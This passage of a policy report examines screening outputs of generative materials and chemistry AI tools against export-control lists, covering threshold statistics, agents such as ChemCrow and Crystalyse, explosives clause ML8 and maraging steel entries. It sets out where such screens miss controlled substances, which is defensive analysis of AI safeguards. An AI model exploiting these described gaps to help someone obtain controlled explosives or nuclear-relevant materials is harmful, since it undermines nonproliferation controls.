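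According to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), the prototype covered eight lists. Tests in 2022 showed that it could match chemicals correctly "under the right circumstances" but was not ready for front-line officers. It could not pick the chemical's name out of a customs form or handle several queries at once. It also failed to convert some names into structures, so testers had to look them up elsewhere. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* describes how a Canadian response team tried it on a laptop during a simulated emergency.

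Costanzi has since written a successor from scratch. American University offers it as a free web application called CMF-CW, which Costanzi announced in June 2026, according to Costanzi Research's *Reports*. CMF-CW checks names and other identifiers against the treaty's schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and the chemical section of the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list.

For materials, the most useful idea in this work is that governments can write broader definitions into their lists once software does the matching, because not every officer has to be a chemist. Costanzi and colleagues also warn against making chemical families so large that they include chemicals of low security risk. Thresholds have the same problem, because a lower number covers more harmless materials.

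At least one AI system already has structure matching built in. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, that runs a check whenever a user asks how to make a molecule. If the molecule is on the treaty's schedules or the Australia Group's list of precursors, the agent stops. Otherwise, the software scores the molecule's similarity to the nearest listed chemical, up to a maximum of 1, and gives a warning if the score is above 0.35. Giving a warning instead of stopping allows for uncertainty about unlisted chemicals, but resemblance is only a rough guide to danger.

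The closest precedent for a threshold screen is routine export classification. Each entry on the US Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *What is an ECCN?* describes this number as a code that identifies the item and indicates its licensing requirements. Exporters have to work out which number, if any, applies to their product, often by comparing a data sheet with a page of technical limits.

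The Assisted Export Control Compliance project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States helps classify products for export control. Its software puts a product's documents into a structured form, retrieves entries that might apply, and tests them using explicit logical rules and a classifier based on meaning. The logical rules presumably apply the thresholds. The software returns a set of possible classification numbers, and an export-control professional makes the decision. The project page gives no accuracy figures.

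The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested whether language models could do the same job. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* calls the preliminary results promising but says the models need testing on more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. It recommends that BIS run a pilot, partly to free staff to process licences faster.

Neither the NCCT nor PNNL's project screens generated materials. Both start with an item that somebody has already identified or described, often because they want to ship it. A company selling carbon fibre has usually measured its strength, so the software only has to read the number and find the right entry. For a generated material, that number is a prediction. The volume also differs, since customs officers together check thousands of declarations a day, while a single graphics processor running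 MatterGen can generate about 12,000 structures a day.

### Do predicted properties catch more?

*ChemGuard-MS* is a rare test of whether adding predicted properties improves a screen, although it deals with drugs and toxic chemicals. The researchers took 132 cases in which regulators had placed a compound under legal control on a known date. For each case, they rebuilt the list of controlled compounds as it stood just before that date and tested whether a screen using only that list would have flagged the compound. In 25 cases the earlier list was too short to use, which left 107.

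The basic screen measured how closely each compound resembled the listed ones in structure and in nine simple physical and chemical properties. The researchers set its cut-off so that about 5% of ordinary background compounds would trigger it. It caught 57 of the 58 compounds whose molecular core already appeared on the list (98.3%), but only 33 of the 49 with a new core (67.3%). The lower rate for new cores matters because generative models are designed to propose new compounds.

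The researchers then added predictions of how strongly each compound would act on twelve targets in the human body, such as receptors in the brain. This did not help with unfamiliar structures, even though the predictions concern what a compound does. The screen caught 89 of the 107 compounds instead of 90, gaining one and losing two. The extra predictions can also raise the scores of ordinary compounds, in which case the cut-off has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%.

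This result is discouraging for property screening, but probably not decisive. A difference of one compound in 107 is too small to show that the predictions did harm. Also, drug activity was a stand-in for the reasons regulators control a drug, whereas a control parameter is the legal test itself. If a list controls fibres above a certain stiffness, a good stiffness prediction directly indicates whether a fibre is controlled. *ChemGuard-MS* does show that each additional prediction brings its own errors, so its benefit has to outweigh them.

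### Most flags would be wrong

Controlled materials are probably rare among the outputs of a general-purpose tool, and this creates a problem even for an accurate screen. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are really controlled, *s* the detection rate (the share of controlled outputs that the screen flags) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of the other outputs that it flags). The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, is:

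precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 100 outputs in a million are controlled, a screen that detects 95% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 95 controlled materials and 9,999 others. Its precision is therefore 0.94%, or roughly one correct flag in 106.

Better detection would barely improve precision, which would still be just under 1% if the screen caught all 100 controlled materials. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 before half the flags were correct. The *ChemGuard-MS* screen had a detection rate of 84% and flagged about 5% of background compounds. At those rates, only about one flag in 600 would be correct in this example.

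The result also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody seems to have published for a real materials tool and which would vary from user to user. Someone generating random crystals might almost never produce a controlled one, but someone who asks for extreme performance in a controlled family could do so often. If one output in a hundred were controlled, 49% of the flags from the same screen, with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, would be correct. A flag would therefore be much more reliable for some requests than for others, so a screen should probably take the user's target into account.

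Composition tests mostly avoid this problem because they involve no prediction. But a correct flag may still be useless, such as one for the hafnium oxide used in computer chips.

The precision calculated above is the chance that a flagged material is controlled, not the chance that its user is building a weapon. If one in a hundred users with controlled outputs had bad intentions, only about one flag in 10,600 would lead to such a person. Under the control lists, licensing officers judge the user's intentions.

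### Errors near the threshold

The false-alarm and detection rates depend on the accuracy of the predictions and the screen's threshold. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 100 in arbitrary units, and the predictions are right on average. Their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of predictions fall within 10 units of the true value.

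If a material's true value is exactly 100, the prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low, so a screen that flags predictions of 100 or more will miss it half the time. Lowering the threshold to 80 cuts the misses to about 2.3% but causes more false alarms, as the table shows.

| True value | Chance of a flag, flagging at 100 | Flagging at 90 | Flagging at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (not controlled) | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
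| 80 (not controlled) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 90 (not controlled) | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 100 (controlled) | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 120 (controlled) | 97.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

How much this matters depends on how many harmless materials sit just below the threshold. Suppose there are 100 controlled materials at exactly 100 and 10,000 harmless ones at 85. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 80 would catch about 48 more controlled materials, but false alarms would rise from about 670 to about 6,900, or around 130 extra false alarms for each additional controlled material caught. Whether this is worth it depends on how bad a miss would be, which is a policy question that modelling can't settle.

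The assumptions in this example are fairly generous. The one compound that Zeni and colleagues made had an estimated stiffness about 24% below the computed figure. If prediction errors had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the screen would have to flag materials at 60 to miss only 2.3% of those at the threshold. Predictions are usually worst for unfamiliar materials, so the margin has to be widest there, and legitimate users doing the most original work would get the most false alarms.

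Prediction errors may also be biased. If predictions were 10 units too low on average, flagging at 80 would miss 15.9% of materials at the threshold instead of 2.3%. With generative models, overestimation is a particular risk. A user who generates thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest predicted values will tend to keep the ones that the model overestimates, an effect often called the winner's curse. The screen would then raise false alarms about materials that would have performed worse than their designers expected.

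Entries with two thresholds also complicate screening. If an entry requires a material to meet either threshold, as the one for carbon fibre does, a screen with independent prediction errors and no safety margin would flag a material exactly at both thresholds 75% of the time. If the entry requires both, as the one for glass fibre does, the screen would flag it 25% of the time. A single margin for the whole list would therefore give uneven protection, so whoever ran the screen would have to set a margin for each entry.

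### What to do with a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the output. With a precision of 0.94%, the tool would withhold about 105 harmless materials for every controlled one. A user who loses 1% of a large batch might not mind much, but a user whose whole project falls under an entry would lose all their results.

*Crystalyse* (2025) describes a materials-design agent that automatically refuses only direct requests for explosives, toxic heavy metals and chemical-weapons precursors. Ambiguous requests go to a second tier, where the agent considers the context. Tiers are sensible, but these depend on the type of material requested rather than on control-list thresholds. The categories are also broad, since the heavy metals include lead, which is used in car batteries, and cadmium, which is used in solar panels.

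Human review avoids many mistaken refusals but takes time. In the example with a million outputs, the screen flags 10,094. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to check them all and find the 95 controlled materials. MatterGen could generate those million structures in about twelve weeks on one graphics processor, so a single processor running non-stop would require three or four full-time reviewers.

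Screening structures after they have been filtered can reduce the workload. The filters that Zeni and colleagues used, for example, cut more than 32,000 structures to 75. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 330 false alarms on the full set but about one on the 75. This approach works only if the hosted service does the filtering, since a user who has already received all 32,000 structures can filter them at home.

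*ChemGuard-MS* gives some idea of how much review would hinder legitimate users. It stops a request if there is evidence against the compound and the user wants to make or acquire it, holds the request for review if the evidence is incomplete, and otherwise lets it through. In its main test, it stopped 93.9% of requests to make or acquire risky compounds and held the rest. It also stopped or held 25.1% of requests to make or acquire ordinary reference compounds.

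Most of that burden came from uncertainty. Only 4.1% of the requests for reference compounds were blocked outright, while 21% went to review because somebody needed to check the compound's identity or source. A materials screen might leave even more cases unresolved, given how many tests it could not run. Sending all of them to reviewers would soon overwhelm the system, but if most of them were let through, the screen would offer little protection on those entries.

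A third option is verified access, which Stewart suggested for users of classifiers. Users prove who they are once, and the tool then shows them flagged outputs without making them justify each request. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes such a design for biology, in which access depends on both the output's risk and the user's verified legitimacy. The design also refuses some outputs at every level of access.

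The burden falls on people no well-known institution can vouch for, such as independent researchers. Even well-placed users may have to wait. *ChemGuard-MS* restricts access to its data and reviews each application individually, with a target of replying within 30 working days. A six-week wait is tolerable for a dataset but would be very frustrating for a design tool that people use every day.

Finally, the tool can log what the screen flagged and let the user continue. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* includes audit logs among the controls it recommends for automated laboratories. Logs can reveal patterns that a single flag cannot, such as an account that returns to the same controlled property for months. But logging doesn't stop the user from getting a flagged output, and it is of little use unless somebody reads the logs.

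Logs also put confidential data at risk. Companies will not want a record of their unpatented materials on someone else's server, and a file of every output that seemed to exceed a control threshold would be a target for theft. Costanzi and colleagues ask for protection against hacking and for confidential searches even in a tool that only checks known chemicals.

Because many flags would be wrong, logging seems the most reasonable default response to a single flag, perhaps with a notice telling the user which entry might apply. The notice would help honest users meet a legal duty they already have. Review and identity checks make more sense when a user accumulates flags or asks an automated laboratory to make the material. Refusing a request because of one predicted value is hard to justify unless the prediction is far above the threshold and the potential harm is severe.

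## Explosives and propellants: how well the lists fit

The entries for hafnium and carbon fibre cover only materials that officials thought to name. The main entry for explosives, ML8 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), can also cover substances that did not exist when officials wrote it. ML8 deals with energetic materials, which are explosives, propellants and similar substances that release stored chemical energy quickly.

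### Names first, then two numbers

One recent legal version of ML8 is in the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Control of Exports (National military export control list) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which a minister signed on 27 May 2026. Its part on explosives has 43 numbered lines, one of them no longer in use. Forty lines name particular substances or small families of them. Line 33 is the performance clause. It covers any explosive not listed elsewhere in that part that has either of two properties:

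- a detonation velocity above 8,700 metres per second (m/s) "at maximum density"
- a detonation pressure above 34 gigapascals (GPa)

Detonation velocity is the speed at which the explosion travels through the material, and 8,700 m/s is about 25 times the speed of sound in air. This velocity depends on how tightly the explosive is packed, so the clause specifies the density. Detonation pressure is the pressure the explosion creates as it passes, and 34 GPa is more than 330,000 times atmospheric pressure.

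The UK government list of December 2025 has the same two numbers. The current US Munitions List does too, according to the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR). But the US clause leaves out some explosives that the Commerce Control List already covers.

Another entry sets lower thresholds, a detonation velocity of 6,800 m/s or a detonation pressure of 18 GPa, for energetic ionic materials that melt between 70 and 100 °C. Governments evidently don't judge military value by detonation velocity alone.

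ML8 identifies most propellants by performance. It covers a solid propellant if its "theoretical" specific impulse, a measure of how much push a rocket gets from a given weight of propellant, exceeds 240, 250 or 260 seconds, depending on the type of ingredients. Other tests concern burning rate, the energy available to drive a projectile and, for one type of propellant, how far it stretches in the cold. Two lines have no numerical threshold. They cover any propellant that contains a listed explosive, and any other propellant specially designed for military use.

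### The numbers are older than the tools

US regulations already had the performance clause in a section dated 15 November 1993, which covers any explosive above 8,700 m/s or 340 kilobars (34 GPa) (U.S. Department of State, 2002). Officials presumably wrote the clause to cover new explosives from human chemists without waiting for the next revision of the list. A 1990s Wassenaar list hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, *Munitions List*) gives the same numbers under "performance parameters". Neither text includes the words "at maximum density", so officials must have added them later.

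The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2012) called the clause a "limited catchall" and proposed lowering its velocity threshold to 8,000 m/s, to match the Nuclear Suppliers Group's.

The explosives entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) covers 14 named substances and any other explosive with a crystal density above 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre *and* a detonation velocity above 8,000 m/s. The US proposal used the same velocity threshold but had no density test, so it would have covered more explosives than the clause officials wanted to match.

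One commenter worried that the change might move products already on the Commerce Control List to the Munitions List. In response, the U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) went back to 8,700 m/s. The published reason therefore concerned which rules applied, not how dangerous an explosive becomes at 8,000 m/s.

| List | Test for an explosive that the list does not name |
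|---|---|
| US rules, 1993 text | Over 8,700 m/s *or* over 340 kilobars |
| Wassenaar list, 1990s | Over 8,700 m/s *or* over 340 kilobars |
| ML8 in Irish law, 2026 | Over 8,700 m/s at maximum density *or* over 34 GPa |
| US Munitions List, current | Over 8,700 m/s at maximum density *or* over 34 GPa |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2023 | Crystal density over 1.8 g/cm³ *and* over 8,000 m/s |

The last row matters for screening software because a dense explosive with a detonation velocity of 8,300 m/s would meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry but might not meet Wassenaar's ML8. A screen that used only ML8 would miss materials that the same government controls for nuclear reasons.

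On the other hand, these thresholds are easy to maintain because they hardly ever change, although governments do still add names to the lists. The UK government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) lists changes to seven munitions entries, but none to ML8. The Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of the updates members agreed in December 2025 does not mention explosives either.

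### Why this is the closest fit

A screen based on ML8 would first compare a candidate's structure with those of the named substances. Structure matching suits this entry because the UK government version covers every chemical with the same structural formula as a listed one, whatever its name or registry number. If nothing matched, the screen would compare the candidate's predicted detonation velocity and pressure with the two thresholds, so it could flag even a candidate from an unfamiliar chemical family.

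The explosives clause works better for generated materials than any other entry discussed so far. Unlike the carbon fibre and nickel entries, it has no test of form, size or intended customer. Its two properties also depend mainly on the substance itself, at least once the density is fixed, so a screen would return fewer undetermined results.

The legal test for propellants is even closer to what software can do. According to the eCFR, theoretical specific impulse is calculated under standard conditions set out in the regulation, so software that follows the same method would be applying that test itself instead of estimating a laboratory result. But a propellant is usually a mixture, and a tool that proposes one compound at a time doesn't supply the rest of it. For a new compound, some inputs to the calculation would themselves be predictions.

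The clause is also of little use to some developers. Most of the explosives ML8 lists are organic compounds, and MatterGen does not generate organic crystals, so an ML8 screen would add little to it. Such a screen could be much more useful for tools that generate molecules.

### A legal test of real substances

The performance clause applies to real substances. Under the UK government definition, explosives are substances or mixtures that "are required to detonate" when used as charges in warheads, demolition and other applications. Nobody has yet detonated or used a newly generated candidate, so a flag would mean only that the candidate might meet the entry if somebody made it and the prediction were correct. Predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar substances and least decisive when the predicted value is near a threshold.

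The clause also gives no test method. The burning-rate line for propellants specifies the test pressure and temperature, but the explosives line specifies only maximum density. Two competent laboratories could presumably measure somewhat different velocities for the same explosive, so even a perfect model would have no single official value to predict.

Performance is also no guide to whether a substance can be made or handled safely. Export officers seldom need to check this, because an explosive that somebody wants to ship already exists and is presumably stable enough to transport. But some of a generative model's highest-scoring candidates may be impossible to make or too unstable to use, and a screen based only on velocity and pressure would flag them as readily as practical explosives.

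The older lists took some account of stability. Both the 1993 US text and the Wassenaar list from the 1990s had a second clause for other organic explosives, with a lower pressure threshold of 250 kilobars. This clause applied only if the explosive remained stable at 250 °C for at least five minutes. The current Irish, British and US texts have no such clause. A developer could add a stability check to a screen, but it would be the developer's own rule, without the list's authority.

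### Performance is a poor measure of harm

The thresholds identify explosives with unusual military performance, but most of the harm explosives cause does not require it. For example, a note in the 1990s Wassenaar list excludes 36 substances, including some of the world's most common explosives, unless they are mixed with military explosives or powdered metals. These common explosives fill bombs and shells and have killed a great many people. The list did not control them as raw materials, presumably because they were already widespread and had large civilian markets.

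Other entries in the lists cover some of the weapons made from explosives and propellants. The munitions entry ML4 covers bombs, grenades and mines, whatever their filling, so it doesn't help in screening candidate substances.

The UK government list also defines improvised explosive devices and notes that people normally make them from non-military components. Someone planning such an attack has little need for a new high-performance explosive, and a screen set at 8,700 m/s would miss most of what they might ask about. A chatbot that can discuss explosives therefore still needs its ordinary refusals, and developers should not treat a result below the threshold as evidence that an answer is safe.

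Even for military purposes, the performance threshold misses some relevant materials. In its 2012 proposal, the U.S. Department of State added some materials by name because they were significant to the military and had little commercial use. Its example was an explosive that the rules then covered only through a broad clause on explosives designed for military application, so the explosive was probably below the performance threshold.

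The same proposal removed that broad clause so that exporters could tell more easily which list applied to them. This was sensible, but it meant that a new explosive with modest performance and real military value might go uncontrolled until officials listed it by name, unless another control applied, such as a catch-all control based on its end use.

The clause doesn't mention price, supply or safety in storage, which I expect a weapons programme to care about as well as speed.

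 They matter to civilian users too.

### Legitimate users and the case against a blanket ban

Mining companies break rock with explosives, and oil companies use small charges to open wells. Export rules have long allowed for these uses. The 1990s Wassenaar entry exempts perforators for oil wells, and the U.S. Department of State text of 2002 excludes certain ordinary blasting caps, caps for seismic surveys and oil-well devices from its controls on military demolition equipment. Mining mostly relies on cheap explosives of ordinary performance, so a threshold screen, unlike a keyword filter, would rarely flag them.

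Aerospace researchers would fare worse, because they want propellants that perform well, and the propellant thresholds identify exactly those. When a commenter asked whether any sounding or research rockets fell outside the Munitions List, the U.S. Department of State answered that the list covers all of them. A flag on a rocket engineer's work could therefore be legally correct even if the project is entirely peaceful.

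Safety researchers have a different reason to use these tools, which is to identify substances that might explode by accident and to develop explosives and propellants that are less likely to go off in a fire or collision. A chemist with no interest in explosives may also want a warning before heating an unfamiliar compound, and a tool that refused every question about energetic materials would not give one.

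Defence laboratories and universities openly publish research that applies machine learning to energetic materials. If developers of general-purpose tools banned all such work, the published research would remain available, and groups able to build their own models could continue. The ban would mainly affect people who rely on others' tools. Some of them might be dangerous, so the ban would have some value. Refusing to design new explosives makes a general chatbot only slightly less useful, but it would limit a specialised research tool much more.

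US regulators faced a similar objection over new explosives. The current US Munitions List covers developmental explosives and propellants funded by the Department of Defense, regardless of their performance. When officials were drafting this rule, a commenter asked them to drop it, saying it would "stymie" fundamental research at universities. The State Department refused but narrowed the rule.

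According to the eCFR, the rule now exempts materials already in production, materials officials have formally assigned to the Commerce Department's rules, and materials the contract identifies as for both civil and military use. Explosives that the Munitions List covers elsewhere get no exemption. The rule applies only to contracts and funding dated 5 January 2015 or later.

This approach relies on facts about a project that no property predictor can supply, such as who is funding it and the terms of the contract. A developer could ask for the same facts when deciding who may see flagged outputs. For a specialised tool, limiting candidates above the thresholds to verified users seems better than banning the subject, provided that everyone can still see warnings about accidental explosions. The same stability prediction can help both a weapons designer and a safety researcher, so the developer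 would still have to decide how much detail to give unverified users.

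## Alloys with nuclear uses: how well the lists fit

The performance clause for explosives suits generated materials because it needs only two numbers, both of which depend mainly on the substance itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's entries for structural metals fit them much less well. Maraging steel, a very strong steel with hardly any carbon, shows why. Governments control it under two entries, one nuclear and one missile-related, but manufacturers also use it for aircraft parts and factory tools.

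### A family, a strength and a size

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry covers maraging steel "capable of" an ultimate tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals (MPa) or more at 20 °C. Ultimate tensile strength is the greatest pulling stress a specimen bears before it breaks. At 1,950 MPa, a wire one square millimetre in cross-section could hold up about 200 kilograms. The entry exempts pieces measuring 75 mm or less in every direction.

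An item is therefore covered only if it belongs to the right family of alloys, can reach the threshold strength, and is large enough. The group's entries for aluminium and titanium alloys set the same kinds of conditions. Their strength thresholds are lower, at 460 MPa for aluminium and 900 MPa for titanium, but they cover only tubes and solid cylinders with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm.

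Under a note to the steel entry, "capable of" includes steel before or after heat treatment. The entry therefore covers a fairly soft block if heat treatment could bring it up to 1,950 MPa, presumably because a buyer could treat the steel after delivery.

This wording dates from July 2023. The Nuclear Suppliers Group updated the list in July 2025, but the strength value seems unchanged, since it also appears in the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (16 December 2025). The nuclear entry in that list is 1C216. Entry 1C116, from the Missile Technology Control Regime, also covers maraging steel. EU and US lists use the same codes.

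| Test | Nuclear entry (1C216) | Missile entry (1C116) | Can a generated crystal answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy family | Maraging steel, with no definition | Maraging steel, with a partial definition | Partly, from its elements |
| Strength at 20 °C | Capable of 1,950 MPa or more | 900 MPa or more after a first heat treatment, *or* 1,500 MPa or more after a second one that hardens it | No |
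| Form or size | Any, unless every dimension is 75 mm or less | Sheet, plate or tubing up to 5 mm thick, *or* tubes with walls up to 50 mm thick and an inner diameter of at least 270 mm | No |
| Use | none | Usable in rockets or drones with a range over 300 km | No |

The nuclear entry covers only steel that the missile entry does not, so software would have to check steel against the missile entry first.

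The US Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, a guide for staff who handle sensitive property, offers a simpler way to apply these entries. It advises staff to concentrate on form and dimensions, because most maraging steel is strong enough for at least one of them. The common grades are named after their strength in thousands of pounds per square inch, so staff can tell a steel's strength from its grade. The guide lists grade 200 (1,379 MPa) as uncontrolled, grade 250 (1,724 MPa) as strong enough for the missile entry, and grade 300 (2,068 MPa) as strong enough for both. It also lists trade names to check for in the paperwork.

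For steels already on sale, a keyword filter that lists grades and trade names would probably work better than screening by predicted strength, although keyword filters otherwise work poorly for materials. The filter would miss a newly designed alloy, which has no grade or trade name.

### When "very low" became a number

Until 2025, the EU's version of the missile entry described the carbon content of maraging steel as "very low". According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, the EU replaced those words with a limit of 0.03% by weight. The British list of December 2025 has the same limit.

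A metallurgist could probably interpret "very low" easily, but software cannot apply it without a numerical cut-off. Two developers could have chosen different cut-offs and reached opposite answers about the same steel. With a specified number, anyone who has a chemical analysis of the steel gets the same answer.

The rest of the definition still requires judgement. The *UK export control list 2025* describes maraging steels as iron alloys "generally characterised by high nickel content" but gives no figure for nickel. It also mentions added elements or precipitates (tiny particles that form inside the metal) that strengthen the alloy. A low nickel cut-off would flag many ordinary alloys, while a high one might miss some maraging steels. The word "generally" seems to apply to the carbon limit as well, so an official could perhaps count a steel with slightly more than 0.03% carbon as maraging.

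Only the missile entry defines maraging steel, so a screen for the nuclear entry would have to borrow that definition. Exporters probably do the same, but applying the definition's carbon limit to the nuclear entry would be the developer's reading of the law.

Another missile-related entry, 1C118, is better suited to software screening. It covers a type of titanium-stabilised stainless steel and gives ranges for chromium and nickel and a minimum for titanium. The US Department of Energy notes that most steels of this general type that its staff encounter are stabilised with nitrogen instead and fall outside the entry. Software could therefore clear many civilian steels from their composition alone. To confirm that a steel falls under the entry, it would also need data on how much of the metal has each of two crystal structures. The department advises staff to settle this from paperwork, data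 sheets or laboratory tests.

Governments could put more numbers in the nuclear entry, but it would take time. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a Technical Experts Group of nuclear scientists and practitioners discusses changes and drafts entries, and all the member governments then have to agree at an annual meeting. The missile regime's carbon limit also took time to reach EU law, which apparently kept the wording "very low" for at least nine months after the regime had settled on a number. The EU summary links that year's changes to regime documents, and the missile regime's document is dated 14 March 2024.

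The definition is probably still current in the EU. The latest EU list took effect on 20 November 2026, and *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB, does not list maraging steel among the main changes. The Brussels Times attributes the update to decisions by the other three regimes, which also suggests that the missile entry did not change. The British amendments due on 1 December 2026 include some "specialised materials", according to Mr. Sanctions, so a developer screening for Britain would have to check those separately.

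### Strength depends on processing

MatterGen users can ask for a bulk modulus, a band gap or a magnetic density, but the maraging steel entries use strength instead. A high bulk modulus does not guarantee high strength, although it seems the nearest substitute because both properties describe how a solid responds to force. A material can resist squeezing well and still snap easily, as ordinary glass does.

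Stiffness comes mostly from the bonds between atoms, so a calculation on one small unit cell can estimate it well. A metal's strength depends much more on its microstructure, which means its crystal grains, the defects in them and any fine particles inside or between them. Heat treatment can change all of these without changing the overall composition.

The missile entry's strength threshold depends on heat treatment. For the same family of steels, it is 900 MPa after the first treatment and 1,500 MPa, two thirds higher, after the second. In *Evaluation of Variations in Solution*, Derimow, Benzing and colleagues (2025) made maraging steel specimens in a single 3D-printing run to keep the chemistry uniform, varied the heat treatment, and pulled small specimens until they broke. Any difference in strength between the groups would then be hard to attribute to composition.

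A model that takes only composition as input gives the same answer for every heat treatment. The nuclear entry covers steel "capable of" a given strength, so a screen does not need the steel's treatment history, but it would have to predict the greatest strength that any treatment could produce. That is probably harder than predicting the strength of one specimen with a known history.

Other entries use properties closer to MatterGen's. The fibre entries use stiffness, though of a fibre pulled lengthwise. Entry 1C003, on magnetic metals, has a threshold of 1.6 tesla for saturation magnetic induction, which is closely related to magnetic density. But that threshold applies only to metal strips that are amorphous, with no regular crystal structure, or made of grains no larger than 50 nanometres. The strips must also be very thin or have a high electrical resistance. Microsoft Research lists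 non-crystalline materials as outside MatterGen's scope, and a unit cell doesn't specify grain size or thickness, which depend on how the metal is made.

According to Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Generative design of inorganic materials*, machine-learning models trained on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 crystals can predict energy and band gap almost as accurately as the standard quantum-mechanical calculations. But generative models, they write, are "limited to perfect, undoped crystals" and have yet to be extended to alloys and disordered materials. Defects such as grain boundaries need simulations much larger than a single unit cell. Models that predict the forces between atoms, such as Meta's UMA, may also perform poorly on highly disordered materials.

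This limit is already loosening. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues cite a model, Dis-GEN, that generates crystals in which different elements share the same sites. But atomic disorder is only one part of a microstructure, and modeling it is not enough to predict tensile strength.

They also propose linking generative models to automated laboratories that would make each promising material, run mechanical and other tests on it, and feed the results back to the model. A threshold screen would work much better with such a laboratory than with a generative model alone, because the laboratory could compare a measured strength with the threshold in the entry and would have a record of how it had treated the specimen.

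### Twenty atoms are too few for a steel

MatterGen can generate unit cells of at most 20 atoms, so an iron alloy with one carbon atom in its cell can have at most 19 iron atoms. With 19 iron atoms, carbon makes up about 1.1% of the weight, roughly 37 times the 0.03% limit in the missile entry. Meeting that limit would require roughly 700 iron atoms for each carbon atom.

A generated iron alloy therefore passes the test if it contains no carbon and fails by a wide margin if it contains any. The carbon limit that the EU added in 2025 is useful for reading a laboratory report, but applying it to MatterGen's outputs only checks whether carbon is present.

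Minor ingredients in alloys often make up only 1% or 2% of the atoms. MatterGen cannot represent them at that level, because its structures have at most 20 atoms and one atom in 20 is 5%. It also gives each atom a fixed place, whereas many real alloys are disordered, as is the known oxide of tantalum and chromium that passed as new.

A screen could still flag every carbon-free structure that contains mostly iron and some nickel, but it would catch many harmless materials, including iron-nickel compounds that researchers study as possible magnets. Each flag could show only that the elements are compatible with maraging steel. The strength, form and size would be unknown, so a reviewer would have almost no basis for judging the material. Leaving radioactive elements out of the training data, as MatterGen's developers did, makes no difference here because structural alloys consist mainly of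 metals such as iron, nickel, aluminium and titanium.

For this entry, a screen on MatterGen's outputs looks hardly worth building. An output screen would make more sense for a tool that designs alloys by composition and treatment and predicts their strength. A screen on requests could also help there, because a user who asks for a 2,000 MPa steel has given the strength figure that the entry uses. Such a request would still be ordinary in some industries.

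### Who would get the false alarms

Many civilian users want very strong metals. The US Department of Energy's guide includes pictures of two maraging steel products, a crankshaft and an industrial die, which is a tool for shaping other materials. *EN 3531:2025* (2025), a standard from the European standards body CEN, specifies a maraging steel for aerospace parts with a tensile strength between 1,750 and 2,000 MPa.

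The nuclear threshold of 1,950 MPa falls inside that range, so two batches that both meet the standard could be on opposite sides of the threshold. Even a small prediction error could put a batch on the wrong side.

A safety margin would reduce the misses but add many false alarms. If prediction errors had a standard deviation of 100 MPa, about 5% of the threshold, a screen would have to flag every prediction of 1,750 MPa or more to miss only 2.3% of steels at exactly 1,950 MPa. That cutoff is the bottom of the aerospace range. The screen would flag half of the steels whose true strength is 1,750 MPa and 84% of those at 1,850 MPa, although none reaches the nuclear threshold.

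Some of the other flags would be legally correct. The aerospace standard covers sheets and strips up to 6 mm thick, and any sheet of 5 mm or less would meet both the strength and form tests in the missile entry. An engineer designing an airliner part could need a licence to export that sheet if officials judged it usable in missiles.

Energy companies would be affected too, mainly through other entries. In 2025 the EU added a note to its entry on metal powders, confirming that the entry covers nickel alloys qualified for "aero, aero-derivative, industrial or marine gas turbine engines". Industrial gas turbines generate electricity, so an engineer looking for a better turbine alloy could trigger a flag even if the work had no connection to aircraft or weapons. The same update created an entry for powders of high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in large proportions.

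Users in these industries would probably get most of the false alarms about structural metals, because the properties they need are close to the thresholds. Battery and solar-cell researchers seldom need a particular tensile strength.

Limits on form and size keep some of these users outside the lists' controls. A small tool part can fall outside the nuclear entry however strong it is, and the aluminium and titanium entries cover only large tubes and cylinders. A generated alloy has no form or size yet, so a screen that assumed it met those limits would flag far more civilian work than the law covers, while one that assumed it didn't would flag nothing.

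The operator of a hosted tool could ask users what they intend to make, but would have to rely on their answers. Any notice shown with a flag should give the entry's size limits as well as its strength threshold, because users will learn the part's actual strength and dimensions only when they make it.

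## New compounds that no list entry covers

A new maraging steel belongs to a family that officials have thought about, but many generated materials will not. Export-control law can treat a new material in one of three ways. If a performance clause applies, exporters need a licence once the material's measured performance is high enough. If a family description applies, they need a licence because of the material's composition or structure, even if nobody had made it when officials wrote the entry. If no entry applies, they generally need a licence only when they have reason to think somebody wants the material for weapons, or when the government tells them so.

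### Performance clauses, families and gaps

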